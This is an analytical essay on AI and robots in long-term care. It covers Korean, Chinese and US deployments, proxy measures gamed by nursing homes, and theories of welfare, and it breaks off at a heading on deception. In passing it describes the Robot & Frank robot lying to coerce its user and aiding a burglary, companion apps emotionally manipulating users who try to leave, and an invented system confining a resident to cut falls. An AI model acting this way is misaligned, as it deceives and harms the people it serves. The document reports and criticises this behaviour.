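# AI for long-term care: specifying and assuring service to a dependent person's interests

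## Long-term care, dependence and the machines now used

Long-term care is continuing help, at home or in an institution, with ordinary activities such as washing, dressing, eating, using the toilet and moving about the house. It is separate from the treatment of an illness. After surgeons mend a broken hip, for example, long-term care begins if the patient can no longer get out of the bath alone. WHO's *Framework for countries to achieve an integrated continuum of long-term care* (2021) gives the goal as the best possible quality of life, with the greatest possible independence and dignity, for someone whose physical or mental capacity has declined significantly.

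Machines now do some of the work of long-term care. A care robot is a physical machine that helps, monitors or keeps company with a dependent person. Assistive AI is software that does such work, with or without a robot body. People use the word "robot" for anything from a humanoid that leads a tai chi class to a capsule-shaped shower chair.

A dependent person is someone who needs another's help, over months or years, to meet basic needs or protect their interests. A woman who washes and dresses herself may still be unable to tell a nurse that her new tablets make her dizzy, so she needs somebody else to notice. Small children need both kinds of help. Most adults who need long-term care are old, but PAHO's *Long-term care*, a page from the WHO's office for the Americas, points out that the need can arise at any age. Most of these adults live in the community and get their help from family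 and friends.

The WHO estimates that about two thirds of people who reach old age will probably need long-term care at some point. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of the population aged 80 and over is expected to rise from 4.6% to 9.8% by 2050, according to Colombo and Suzuki (2023). But the OECD counted 5 long-term care workers per 100 people aged 65 and over in both 2013 and 2023. It blames low wages, physical and mental strain and insecure contracts for the difficulty of recruiting more. The flat ratio probably understates the pressure on carers, since an 85-year-old usually needs much more help than a 66-year-old.

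### Care and service

The political scientist Joan Tronto has argued for much of her career that a shortage of care is more than a shortage of tasks performed, such as baths, meals and checks at night. *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) sets out the four phases into which she and Berenice Fisher divided care. Somebody first notices a need ("caring about"), somebody accepts responsibility for it ("caring for"), somebody does the work ("caregiving"), and somebody finds out whether the work met the need ("care-receiving"). Tronto holds that care is incomplete until the need is met, and that checking often reveals new needs, which start the process again.

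A service is simpler than care because it ends when its task is done. A bath service has succeeded once the client is clean, but a carer who bathes a man may notice a bruise on his hip and then need to find out what caused it. *Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) lists several warning signs of a bad institution, including treating care as a commodity rather than a process and taking needs as given. Tronto argues that because needs change, an agency that assumes they are fixed will probably do harm when it tries to meet them.

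Much human care is also delivered as a timed service. *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that under Korea's present programme for older people at home, a caregiver typically visits once or twice a week for between thirty minutes and an hour. A caregiver can't notice much in that time, and a sensor that runs all day might catch something they would miss. But nearly all the machines now in use do only part of the third phase, giving care, or a narrow part of the first, noticing a need. They leave the responsibility and the checking to whoever is around.

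### What the machines do, and how far alone

Physical help comes mostly from single-purpose equipment. Developers at a showcase in Seoul in September 2026 presented a shower chair, a device that handles excretion, a portable feeding unit, a sliding transfer system for cramped homes, and a bed that shifts its occupant to prevent pressure sores (The Korea Times, *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled*, 2026). Feeding robots have been used in homes on a small scale. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), for example, cites a five-day home deployment with two community researchers.

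Monitoring doesn't require a robot. Door contacts, motion sensors, smart mattresses and wearable devices feed software that alerts a person when something looks wrong. Reminding doesn't require one either. The system in *Remindful* (2026) ran on ordinary tablets in two households where someone had dementia. In one of them, it delivered 979 reminders in eight weeks, or about seventeen a day. Family members configured the reminders and received alerts and summaries. Companion machines offer conversation, games, music and exercise, and range from tabletop devices such as ElliQ, which is designed for older people, to full-size humanoids.

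The supervision of children is the least developed category so far. *550万护理缺口，养老机器人能填补吗？* (王, 2026), a Chinese business article on whether robots can fill a gap of 5.5 million carers, describes stands at the 2026 World Robot Conference where robots folded clothes, tidied up and chatted with children. Chatting with a child, as AI toys also do, is companionship, which is very different from keeping the child safe with no adult in the room.

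Machines also vary, independently of all this, in how much they do without a human present. In the care-facility study in *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), people drove a wheeled robot called Stretch with a gamepad and typed the sentences it spoke, so humans made all the decisions behind what residents saw and heard. Monitoring systems are usually partly automated, with software raising the alarm and a person going to look. At the most autonomous end, *Co-STAR* (2026) reports leaving a robot for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia, to run sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy (a programme of structured mental activity) by itself. The lead researcher attended on the first day. All nine participants had enough capacity to consent, so the study left out the people who would find it hardest to be alone with a machine.

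### Three deployments in 2026

*Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, of Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia following a brain injury in a 2012 car crash, and Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They had trouble finding home aides, and a laboratory at the University of New Hampshire placed a Stretch 4 with them, a later model of the robot that people steered by gamepad in the 2023 study. Several times a day, the robot leaves its charging station to deliver a prompt. In one that the reporter describes, it asked aloud whether Brian wanted to exercise now, yes or no, and showed a workout video on its screen after he said yes.

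The couple keep Robbie's care protocol on the wall. It lists exercise instructions, meal and medicine reminders, an evening routine, and washing prompts that start only after Brian has entered the bathroom. The protocol is a clear example of a *service function*, meaning the task a system is meant to perform, as written down.

The evidence of benefit is the couple's own warm account. Brian says he could not remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the robot "kind of set me free almost". Brenda says it spares her hours of daily work. Their testimony deserves weight because they are the people concerned, but it comes from one household in a pilot, with a university team on hand. GOOD's *A dementia patient and his wife got their lives back* reports that the team's stated aim is to complement human caregivers rather than replace them. But Brenda, who used to be afraid to leave Brian for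 long, now leaves him with the robot, Robbie, while she goes out for groceries or mahjong. The family has come to rely on it as the only caregiver in the flat during those hours, though nobody redesigned it for that role.

The Shenzhen Nursing Home, in southern China, is the showpiece for robots in long-term care. It began introducing them in 2019, and in August 2026 Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described an activity room full of them. One recited a poem while a few residents followed along, another led tai chi, and a third played Chinese chess. A small walking robot called Wukong, made by UBTECH, responded to an old woman's story about her youth with a brief summary of her feelings and some words of comfort. A wheeled humanoid delivered supplies and folded clothes.

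If the reporter's account is accurate, the robots can do these things in a real nursing home, with residents who seem to enjoy it. The account does not show that they do so routinely, and the robot in the opening scene had arrived in its box that morning. The broader claims come from interested parties. The home's vice president says robots play an increasingly important role in companionship and "psychological counseling". UBTECH says that its emotional model recognises more than 20 fine-grained emotions with over 90% accuracy, and that pre-orders for its new U1 humanoids have passed 10,000. The accuracy figure comes with no information about whose faces and voices the company tested, which matters a good deal if the users have had strokes or have dementia. The pre-orders show only that buyers are interested. In the same article, an analyst at the market research firm IDC said that large-scale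 practical use was still at a development stage.

The third case is more mundane and reaches far more people. In a district of Hefei, in eastern China, a state-financed programme has put sensors into the homes of more than 600 older people who live alone, most of them at least 80. Origo's *Már robotok vigyáznak az idősekre Kínában* (2026), a Hungarian report that relays Chinese state media, says that community workers get an alert on their phones if the front door stays shut for more than 24 hours or the smoke detector goes off. They follow up about a dozen alerts a day and bring in relatives or officials where necessary. An official says that visits alone could hardly catch every emergency in time, which is plausible. But the rule is crude. A woman who falls just after coming home may lie there for a day before the alert, while one who stays in for more than a day with a cold will get a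 visit she did not need. The unneeded visit does little harm, because a person goes to check.

Humanoid robots attract most of the attention but matter least for now. The Associated Press report says they are far from useful in most homes and could endanger people with limited mobility by tripping. Even Global Times' *Eldercare reveals genuine commercial momentum behind China’s robot boom*, an opinion piece defending the industry, says they will not take on a substantial share of caregiving in the short term. Korea's government plans to test sensor-equipped homes in 400 households through 2027 and introduce mobile care robots only after 2030.

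### Whose wishes

Brian Marquis did not buy his robot (Stretch 4 sells for nearly $30,000). The National Institute on Aging funded the pilot, the university configured the system, and Brenda wrote the first email. A care system might serve the wishes of at least six parties: the dependent person, the family, the staff, the provider who runs the home or visiting service, the payer (an insurer, a public body or the family again), and the maker. 王 argues that the commercial turning point for eldercare robots will come when institutions, families and payers can calculate the value the machines create. That forecast is probably right, but it does not include the old person among those who calculate the value.

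Surveys from Kyung Hee University in Seoul, reported in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), give some idea of how older people's wishes differ from care workers'. Among 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community, demand was highest for help with safety and emergencies, with 32.7% wanting safety checks during toileting and bathing and 30.8% wanting help getting to the bathroom at night. Among 115 nursing home workers, demand was strongest for help with moving people, which they also rated as their heaviest burden. Part of the gap must come from the settings, since the older people lived at home rather than in nursing homes, though both groups worried about falls. The older respondents' fears are more telling, as 31.7% disliked the thought of a robot touching their body and 29.8% worried that fewer people would come to see them. A machine that takes over lifting and reduces visits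 would please staff and payer by doing the two things these respondents feared.

Tronto describes a case in which nobody is unreasonable. An old woman has become very frail with osteoporosis, and her daughter has to find a safe arrangement for her. The assisted-living homes nearby refuse pets, a standard rule that suits their own convenience. The mother refuses to move because her life would be greatly diminished without her dog.

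Suppose the family installs a monitoring system so that she can stay where she is. The disagreement is now about the system's settings. The daughter may want a camera in every room, while the mother may want none. A payer will want to know whether the system delays her move to a nursing home. A designer who has promised fewer falls has a reason to side with the homes about the dog, because a woman with brittle bones could trip over it.

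### The specification problem

Before the machine is switched on, the designer, or whoever configures the system, must write down what serving this person means in terms the machine can act on, such as prompting him to wash when he enters the bathroom or alerting a neighbour after 24 hours. Any product designer has to do something like this, and usually gets it partly wrong. Ordinary users then complain, change the settings or return the product, but when the user is a dependent person, the mistakes may never be corrected.

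A person who depends on care may not be able to get a mistake corrected. They may not notice it, or may have forgotten it by evening. If they object to the machine, it may not register the objection. In *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) tested a home robot with five people with dementia, who enjoyed using it, but its speech recognition frequently failed to recognise what they said. If they object to a human being instead, that person may discount what they say. Tronto observes that institutions tend to treat suggestions from the people receiving care as resistance or obstruction.

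Interviews in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) suggest that a home robot should not always correct a man with dementia who believes that it is morning when it is evening. Carers often deliberately left such mistakes uncorrected to keep the person calm, and ten participants stressed that in some situations the robot should bring in a caregiver. The designer therefore needs to make the rule for correcting him depend on the man, his mood and what he is about to do.

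Conditions that fit Brian Marquis now may not fit him in six months. The WHO framework stresses that an older person's abilities can improve as well as decline over time, and warns that a service that does what someone can still do for themselves may weaken that ability and leave them more dependent. The prompt to wash that Marquis needs today could be too little help for him next year, or too much for a patient who is recovering.

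In most of these cases the correction has to come through someone else, usually a relative, which introduces a bias. Seven participants in the disorientation interviews said that the caregiver's tolerance for a system strongly influences whether a household adopts, keeps or abandons it. A robot that suits the caregiver can therefore stay for years even if it serves the person with dementia slightly poorly. Where that person lives alone, as the old people in the Hefei programme do, no one else in the house can notice the problem.

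## How a machine can perform its service and fail the person

A machine can perform its service exactly as specified and still leave the person worse off. If Brian Marquis goes into the bathroom to be sick, his robot will probably prompt him to wash anyway, and the morning will look normal in a log of delivered prompts.

Welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, but on most accounts pain, company and the freedom to go for a walk all affect it. The gap between service function and welfare is the difference between how well a system does its written task and how well the person fares as a result. The gap is worst when a change that raises the system's score makes the person's life worse.

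A machine can perform its service and still fail the person for four main reasons. First, a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for what people want, can improve without serving its purpose. For example, a nursing home that counts falls because it wants residents to be safe may find a way to lower the count that makes nobody safer. Second, a specification can omit a good altogether, in which case the system will give up any amount of that good for a slightly better score. Third, the specification can serve the wrong beneficiary, such as night staff who want quiet. Fourth, the person's needs can change after someone has written them down. Most real failures have more than one of these causes, but they are worth distinguishing because they require different repairs.

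### Thirty walks a month

In an invented example, a nursing home resident takes 30 walks a month, each with a 2% risk of a fall, so she falls 0.6 times a month on average. The home installs a system whose only task is to minimise falls. It holds the garden door shut or suggests television when she reaches for her coat, which reduces her walks to 5 a month and her average falls to 0.1.

Suppose that a walk adds 1 to her welfare and a fall takes away 10. Before the system arrived, her welfare was 30 − (0.6 × 10) = 24. Now it is 5 − (0.1 × 10) = 4. The home could report the five-sixths drop in falls as a success, even though her welfare has dropped by the same proportion.

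Falls and her welfare drop together because the specification counts the risk of each walk but omits its benefit to her. That benefit is 1, so after subtracting the risk, each walk is worth 1 − (0.02 × 10) = 0.8 to her. Whenever the system prevents a walk, its score improves by 0.02 falls and she loses 0.8, so it scores best when she never walks.

How bad this is depends on how much a fall would harm her. If the harm were greater than 50, the risk would outweigh the pleasure of the walk (0.02 × 50 = 1), and the system would be right to keep her in. A figure of 50 isn't absurd for someone with brittle bones, who might never walk again after breaking a hip. But the system would be right by luck, since its objective doesn't include the value of a walk.

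The sums also use a fixed risk of 2% per walk. The risk would probably rise, because someone who walks five times a month instead of thirty loses strength and balance. The table extends the example to higher risks, which are also invented.

| Situation | Walks a month | Risk per walk | Falls a month | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 24 |
| System limits walks | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 4 |
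| She loses some strength | 5 | 6% | 0.3 | 2 |
| She loses more strength | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Home removes the system at 6% risk | 30 | 6% | 1.8 | 12 |

At a risk of 6%, she falls half as often as she did at the start, so the home's chart shows an improvement. At 10%, a walk does her no good on balance, but the chart still shows an improvement. If the home switches the system off when her risk has reached 6% and she goes back to her old habits, she will fall three times as often as she did originally (bottom row). Anyone who compares the months with and without the system will conclude that it was protecting her. Gradual, supervised exercise might bring the risk down again, but a system that minimises this month's falls would never propose it.

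Even before AI, long-term care staff could stop a resident from walking with a belt, a bed rail or a sedating drug, but none of these guarantees fewer injuries. A resident can struggle against a belt, or climb over a rail and fall further, and loses strength while restrained. Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*, which introduces a podcast on dementia research, lists sedation and falls among the adverse effects of antipsychotics. A sedated resident may therefore walk less often but be more likely to fall each time.

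Official targets for falls are about as narrow as the invented one. The US government measures the percentage of a nursing home's residents who have had one or more falls with major injury, and this counts towards the home's star rating and a payment programme. It doesn't measure whether the residents still walk. From January 2027, officials will also look for such injuries in insurance claims. Skilled Nursing News' *‘Little Opportunity to Prepare’* (2026) quotes a specialist at a nursing association who warns that homes' rates could worsen even if falls and injuries don't increase, partly because the homes don't control how hospitals code a diagnosis.

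### The antipsychotic measure

American nursing homes have already had a large failure of this sort. Antipsychotic drugs treat disorders such as schizophrenia, but they can also sedate people, and the US drug regulator warns that they may raise the risk of death in elderly patients with dementia. In 2012 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees almost 16,000 nursing homes, began to track the percentage of long-stay residents who received antipsychotics. In 2015 it added the figure to the homes' star ratings. A resident with schizophrenia may well need the drugs, so the measure left out anyone whom the home itself reported as having schizophrenia.

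The US health department's inspector general compared the schizophrenia diagnoses that nursing homes reported with residents' insurance records in *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (HHS OIG, 2022). Between 2015 and 2019, the number of residents reported as having schizophrenia rose by 35%. The number of those residents with no matching diagnosis in their insurance records rose by 194%, from 6,465 to 19,009. In one home with the top rating, insurance records supported the diagnosis for only 3 of the 36 residents reported as having it. Symptoms of schizophrenia rarely first appear in old age, so the rise in reported cases is hard to explain medically.

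Prescribing also changed. From 2011 to 2019, the share of long-stay residents prescribed an antipsychotic fell from 31% to 22%. Relabelling can't explain that drop, because the figures come from pharmacy claims and include residents labelled with schizophrenia. But the share on anticonvulsants, which also act on the brain and have serious side effects, rose from 28% to 40%, and the share on at least one psychotropic drug stayed at about 80%. If the measure was meant to reduce the number of people on psychotropic drugs, it seems to have achieved little. However, HHS OIG did not review medical records, and doctors will have prescribed some of the anticonvulsants for epilepsy or nerve pain.

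HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), which draws on 40 government inspections, reports that staff at some of the homes admitted adding the diagnosis to improve their ratings. One home's reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from over 80% to 5% within a few years, while its staff systematically added schizophrenia to residents' records. At some homes, the electronic records system raised an alert for any resident who was taking an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis, which effectively prompted nurses to add one.

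The inspections date from 2018 to 2021, according to ASCP (2026), the professional society for pharmacists who review medicines in care homes. They were also hand-picked, and in HealthDay's *Nursing Homes Accused of False Diagnoses to Hide Drug Use*, an executive of the industry's trade association objects that they are not evidence of national trends. Research by Theresa Shireman of Brown University, summarised by Michigan Medicine, provides a stronger objection. She found no increase in new excluding diagnoses among residents with dementia after either the 2012 policy or the 2015 one.

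Her result and the inspector general's can both be true. A count that was already rising before 2015 could keep rising at the same pace after the star rating was introduced. The unsupported diagnoses were also clustered in 99 homes, few enough that they could be hidden in a national average. Some homes certainly gamed the measure, but it is much less clear whether the star rating caused the national rise.

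### Drugs for the benefit of staff

The same 40 inspections show why some homes gave the drugs. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026) reports that a psychiatrist at one home told an inspector the medication was more for the benefit of the staff. At a home in Virginia, a woman with dementia made noise at night when, according to her family, staff took a long time to answer her call light. The home gave her an antipsychotic and recorded night-time yelling as the reason. A monitoring system meant to reduce disturbance at night would score a quieter corridor as a success whether staff had given her the drug or answered her light promptly.

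Callousness doesn't explain all of this. Another psychiatrist said that a resident who got monthly injections would do fine without them, but that the staff lacked the manpower to deal with his behaviour. The American Psychiatric Association also accepts the drugs for dementia patients whose symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing to them, once staff have tried other approaches. So the right rate of use is probably above zero, and a measure that always treats lower use as better will at some point reward a home for withholding treatment.

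One of the cases is a clear example of a need that changed. A psychologist noticed that a man with dementia seemed a little more agitated, and his doctor raised the dose of his antipsychotic. The man turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from hospital much improved, even singing, but nobody reviewed the higher dose. An automatic dispenser would have repeated this mistake more consistently, by giving him the prescribed dose at the prescribed hour long after the reason for it had gone.

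Nobody knows how common such cases are. HHS OIG's *Nationwide Analysis of Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2026), a project announced in June, should establish how many of the residents who get these drugs have dementia, but a count of prescriptions won't show whose convenience the drugs served.

### *Robot & Frank*

In these homes the residents lost out partly because staff were short of time or wanted a better rating. A machine with no such interests can still fail someone if its goal is too narrow. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) uses the film *Robot & Frank* to teach this point to computer science students. Frank is a retired jewel thief with dementia, and his children get him a robot so he can stay in his own home. The robot's overriding goal is Frank's health. Frank hates hiking and steamed cauliflower, so the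 robot looks for a long-term project that will keep him mentally engaged and physically active. Planning a burglary does both, so the robot helps him rob his rich neighbours.

It also lies to him to get him walking, telling him that if he dies of eating cheeseburgers, its owners will wipe its memory. Later it admits that it doesn't care about its memory and mentioned the wipe only to coerce him.

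The proxy works fairly well in this story, since the planning does keep Frank active. But the goal omits nearly everything else that matters to him or the people around him. Burton and colleagues conclude that the robot preserves Frank's physical health by directly sacrificing his moral well-being, and so has a limited understanding even of its own task.

Frank is arguably having a better time than he would with the cauliflower. Burton and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the heist pushes him to new levels of excellence at what he is good at. Late in the film, Frank reconsiders whether it was the right sort of excellence. Moral well-being is therefore hard to add to a specification, since the designer would have to settle a question on which Frank changes his mind. The harm to the neighbours is easier to establish, because they lose their jewels whatever anyone thinks of Frank's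 character. One of the questions that Burton and colleagues suggest for class discussion, and leave open, is whether a robot should stop an elderly person from walking around the house because of the risk of a fall.

### Companions that discourage leaving

An AI companion is a system designed to simulate a continuing personal relationship with its user. Time spent in the app is much easier to measure than good company, and firms that earn their revenue from advertising and subscriptions have a financial reason to increase that time. Time is a fair proxy for good company up to a point, since people do linger with friends, but it stops being one when the user wants to leave.

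*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six widely used apps respond when a user says goodbye. For each app, the researchers ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with the companion before the researchers sent a goodbye. Two people classified the companions' replies. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, for instance by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so the technology does not make them inevitable.

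The researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When the companion replied with a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 messages after the goodbye and stayed for another 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain the extra time. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative farewells in the experiment, and enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of them. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in three quarters of them, people said again that they wanted to leave.

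These tactics may not serve the company for long either, since a later experiment found that they made people more inclined to quit the app. The participants were ordinary adults, paid volunteers who could close the window, and another minute or so of chat did them no great harm. But many of them kept replying out of politeness, and a lonely person, or one who has forgotten already saying goodbye, would presumably find it harder to leave. Some older people in the Korean survey feared losing their visitors to robots, and a companion whose target is hours of conversation would score highest with someone who has no visitors.

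### Whether a longer list of measures closes the gap

An engineer might say that all these specifications left out too much. The walking system should count walks as well as falls, CMS should track every sedating drug, and Frank's robot should obey the law. This argument has considerable merit. If the system in the invented example scored each walk at 1 and each fall at −10, it would let the resident keep her 30 walks.

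CMS has also had some success in repairing the antipsychotic measure. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains that the new version checks reports of schizophrenia against insurance records, so a home can no longer exclude a resident from the figures just by reporting the diagnosis. It also catches prescriptions that fall outside the seven-day window on which homes report. The change raised the measured national rate of antipsychotic use from 14.64% to 16.98% without any new prescriptions, because the old version had been missing people.

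But every item added to a system's objective needs a weight. The walking system keeps the resident in or lets her out depending on whether a fall would be worse for her than missing 50 walks. The number of missed walks that would be as bad as a fall will differ between her and the woman in the next room. The designer still has to find that number, and the resident may not be able to supply it.

New items also tend to need exceptions. HHS OIG sensibly urged CMS to watch a range of psychotropic drugs, so that homes don't move residents from closely monitored drugs to less monitored ones. But a measure that counted anticonvulsants would have to exclude people with epilepsy, and the homes exploited a diagnosis exclusion last time. Exclusions also go wrong through honest mistakes. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* reports that the repaired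 measure wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia when it was released in January 2026. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* describes a similar error with hospice patients, who made up about 2% of the residents in the measure that quarter. CMS expected neither error to change ratings much.

ASCP proposes a measure that would separate appropriate from inappropriate use by taking account of the care team's documented reasons for giving the drug. This comes closer to measuring what matters, but it relies on records written by the staff whose care is being measured, and staff at some of the inspected homes had falsified such records to improve their ratings.

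A longer list helps least when it serves the wrong person or when the person's needs have changed. If the night shift writes the list, adding items will describe more fully what the night shift wants. Frank's robot offers to add state and federal law to its programming, but Frank is planning a burglary and declines. Had he accepted, the burglary would not have gone ahead, but the robot could have kept lying to him about its memory, because that is legal. As for changed needs, CMS set its scoring bands in April 2026 using data from the last quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025. Data that old may be good enough for comparing nursing homes, but they are useless for noticing that a man has recovered from pneumonia.

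One woman in the 2026 inspections hated the spray of the shower nozzle and was much calmer when staff poured water over her from a cup. Somebody who bathed her had worked this out, but nobody recorded it in her written care plan. The home gave her antipsychotics for her behaviour, some of which the spray had provoked. A national list of measures will never include a detail this specific to one person.

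## What welfare is, and whether a deceived person can be well served

Anyone who designs a system to improve a person's life has to assume something about what makes a life go well. Philosophers have mostly given three answers: feeling happy, getting what you want, and having certain goods, such as friendship, that are worth having whatever you think of them. A woman who is warm, well fed and on good terms with her daughter is doing well by all three. The answers conflict when a machine makes someone without company feel that they have it, as critics accuse companion robots of doing.

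### Three accounts of welfare

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well so far as it contains pleasure rather than pain. A care system built on this view would try to lift moods and prevent distress. It could serve even someone who can no longer say what she wants, because fear and contentment usually still show. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a long-standing critic of care robots, objects in *Robots in aged care* (2015) that a hedonist would have to approve of a home that strapped its residents to their beds and kept them in ecstasy on morphine. A morphine drip is often good care for someone in her last days, but hardly anyone would want it for a woman who could be out in the garden with a friend.

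Sætra (2020), in *First, They Came for the Old and Demented*, applies the same worry to robots. He argues that if a rise in reported well-being is enough to justify giving a patient a robot, it would also justify wiring all of us to a computer that kept us perfectly satisfied.

On the second account, a life goes well so far as the person gets what they want. A system built on it would learn people's wishes and carry them out. The wishes have to actually come true, not just seem to. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* reports interviews about giving Pepper, a humanoid robot, the voice of a relative, and quotes an older participant who refused: "That would deceive me, I don't want that." If he wants his son to visit, a robot with the son's voice might cheer him up as much as a visit would, but his wish would still be unmet.

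Wishes can also be trivial or self-destructive. Sparrow mentions someone who wants only to collect bottle tops, and a depressed person who wants everything they once valued to collapse. A bigger problem for long-term care is that people lower their hopes to suit their circumstances, which philosophers call adaptive preference. A resident who has had no visitors for a year may stop wanting any, and on this account she is better off than when she still hoped for them. One response is to count only the wishes she would have if she were fully informed and had thought about them. Sparrow doubts this works, because it is hard to say which wishes are reasonable without first saying which things are worth wanting.

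The third account is the objective list. Sparrow's list includes health, freedom from pain, friends, material comfort and access to beauty. A system built on it would try to find the resident a visitor even after she had stopped asking. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum prefer to count a person's capability to obtain such goods, which leaves more of the choice with her. On their view, the system should make sure she can get to the choir but needn't make her take part. The obvious danger of a list is that somebody else writes it. Sparrow replies that people's lists overlap to a remarkable degree, but he concedes that people rank the items differently, and a system needs a ranking when keeping the resident safe conflicts with giving her company.

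### The home without staff

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, imagine a home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents. The residents never have to deal with a human being from outside the home, apart from relatives and community workers. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, treat it as obvious that such a home would be a dystopia.

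Nine years later, Sparrow imagined a care home that was a much harder case for his own view. It stands between two factories and has no windows, only screens that mostly show famous parks and gardens. The beds turn and lift the residents, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them. Medical staff in an Indian call centre treat them through another robot. Nobody from outside has visited for five years, but the home is full of laughter because the residents chat all day with robot companions. Sparrow grants that they may be happier than in a real home with overworked and sometimes rude staff. He thinks this is very unlikely, since people need human contact, but he allows it so that his objection doesn't depend on the residents being miserable.

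A hedonist has to prefer this home to many real ones. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the judgment depends on what the residents want. Sparrow accepts that some people would rather have a machine bathe or dress them than a stranger, but the Korean survey suggests that many would not. On an objective-list theory, the home does well on health, comfort and freedom from pain. It isn't clear that it fails even on friendship, since the residents have one another and can see their relatives on a screen. Sparrow therefore needs a more specific objection than loneliness.

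### Recognition and respect

His complaint is that the residents lack two goods, which he calls recognition and respect. The argument has four premises:

1. Welfare has objective parts, so someone can be happy, and have what they want, and still be badly off.
2. Recognition and respect are among those parts.
3. Robots can't provide either of them.
4. The economics of care will lead providers to use robots in place of the people who can.

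Sparrow concludes that developing care robots will tend to move elderly care towards homes without staff, even though the engineers do not intend this.

He uses "recognition" to mean social relations that acknowledge someone as a particular individual and a valued member of a community. An official recognizes a citizen by treating her courteously, and someone who insults her denies her that recognition. Respect means that others give a person's aims the same weight as anyone else's, for example by giving her a vote. Assaulting her denies her respect.

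The morphine example gives the first premise some support, but a defender of the second account can also explain it, because almost nobody who understood the offer would accept the drip. Sparrow could reach much of his conclusion from people's wishes alone, since most people want others to value them. That argument would not cover people who don't care whether others value them, such as committed misanthropes, or who can't tell whether others do.

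Those cases matter a great deal in dementia care. Sparrow holds that even a person with severe dementia has a better life when others treat her with recognition and respect, whether or not she is aware of it. Suppose two care assistants make fun of a resident in front of her and she takes it for friendly chat. Most people would agree that the assistants have wronged her. It is much less clear whether they have also made her life worse, as Sparrow's argument requires.

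He bases the third premise on the claim that machines have no inner life and don't share human vulnerability. Sparrow and Sparrow give the example of tears. They argue that sometimes the only right response to a friend's suffering is to show that we are frail in the same way, which a robot isn't. They add that even carrying out an old person's instructions is different when a robot does it, because a cleaner who moves an armchair to where a woman wants it is another human being giving her opinion some weight.

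The legal philosopher John Danaher discusses the machine-run home in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He sees no reason in principle why a robot couldn't be a person with a mental life. The Sparrows think this highly unlikely, but they agree that there would presumably be nothing wrong with a robot friend that felt real affection. Danaher also argues that we never have access to anyone else's mind, human or otherwise, and can judge it only by behaviour, so a robot that behaved exactly like a good carer could fill that role.

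This second reply depends on how much behaviour we look at. The apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested sometimes told departing users that the companion would suffer without them. That looks like attachment over one evening, but people who are attached to you also put up with inconvenience for your sake and let you leave when you want to go to bed. Danaher accepted that robots were unlikely to match human behaviour in the near future, and claimed instead that in many cases they would complement human relationships.

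The fourth premise concerns whether robots would replace human carers. Sparrow's case against actually using robots depends on it, because a robot that can't recognise anyone does no harm to a resident who still gets recognition from the nurse. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so a manager who needs to save money will try to cut staff costs first. They also note that for many frail people the only regular human contact is with whoever washes them or cleans the room. Sparrow adds that advocates often justify care robots by the coming shortage of carers, but robots can only make up for a shortage by doing work that people would otherwise have done.

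This reasoning is plausible, but it is a prediction from incentives. Neither paper compares staff hours before and after a home bought robots. There is also some evidence against it. Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, mentions Paro, a furry robotic seal that increased social interaction by giving people something to gather round and talk about. In some homes, such as the Marquises', there was hardly anyone to displace.

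Sparrow anticipates the reply that people like the Marquises have chosen their robot freely. He says that losing recognition is still bad for them, and that people can only choose among the options they have. If a society spends its money on robots when it could have raised carers' wages, old people will have to choose between a robot and no help, and they will take the robot and adapt to it. He adds that the designers have already decided which of the user's activities the machine will support, and that engineers, officials and companies have far more power than an isolated old person. All of this seems right as a criticism of policy, but it gives Brenda Marquis no reason to send the robot back.

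### The deception argument

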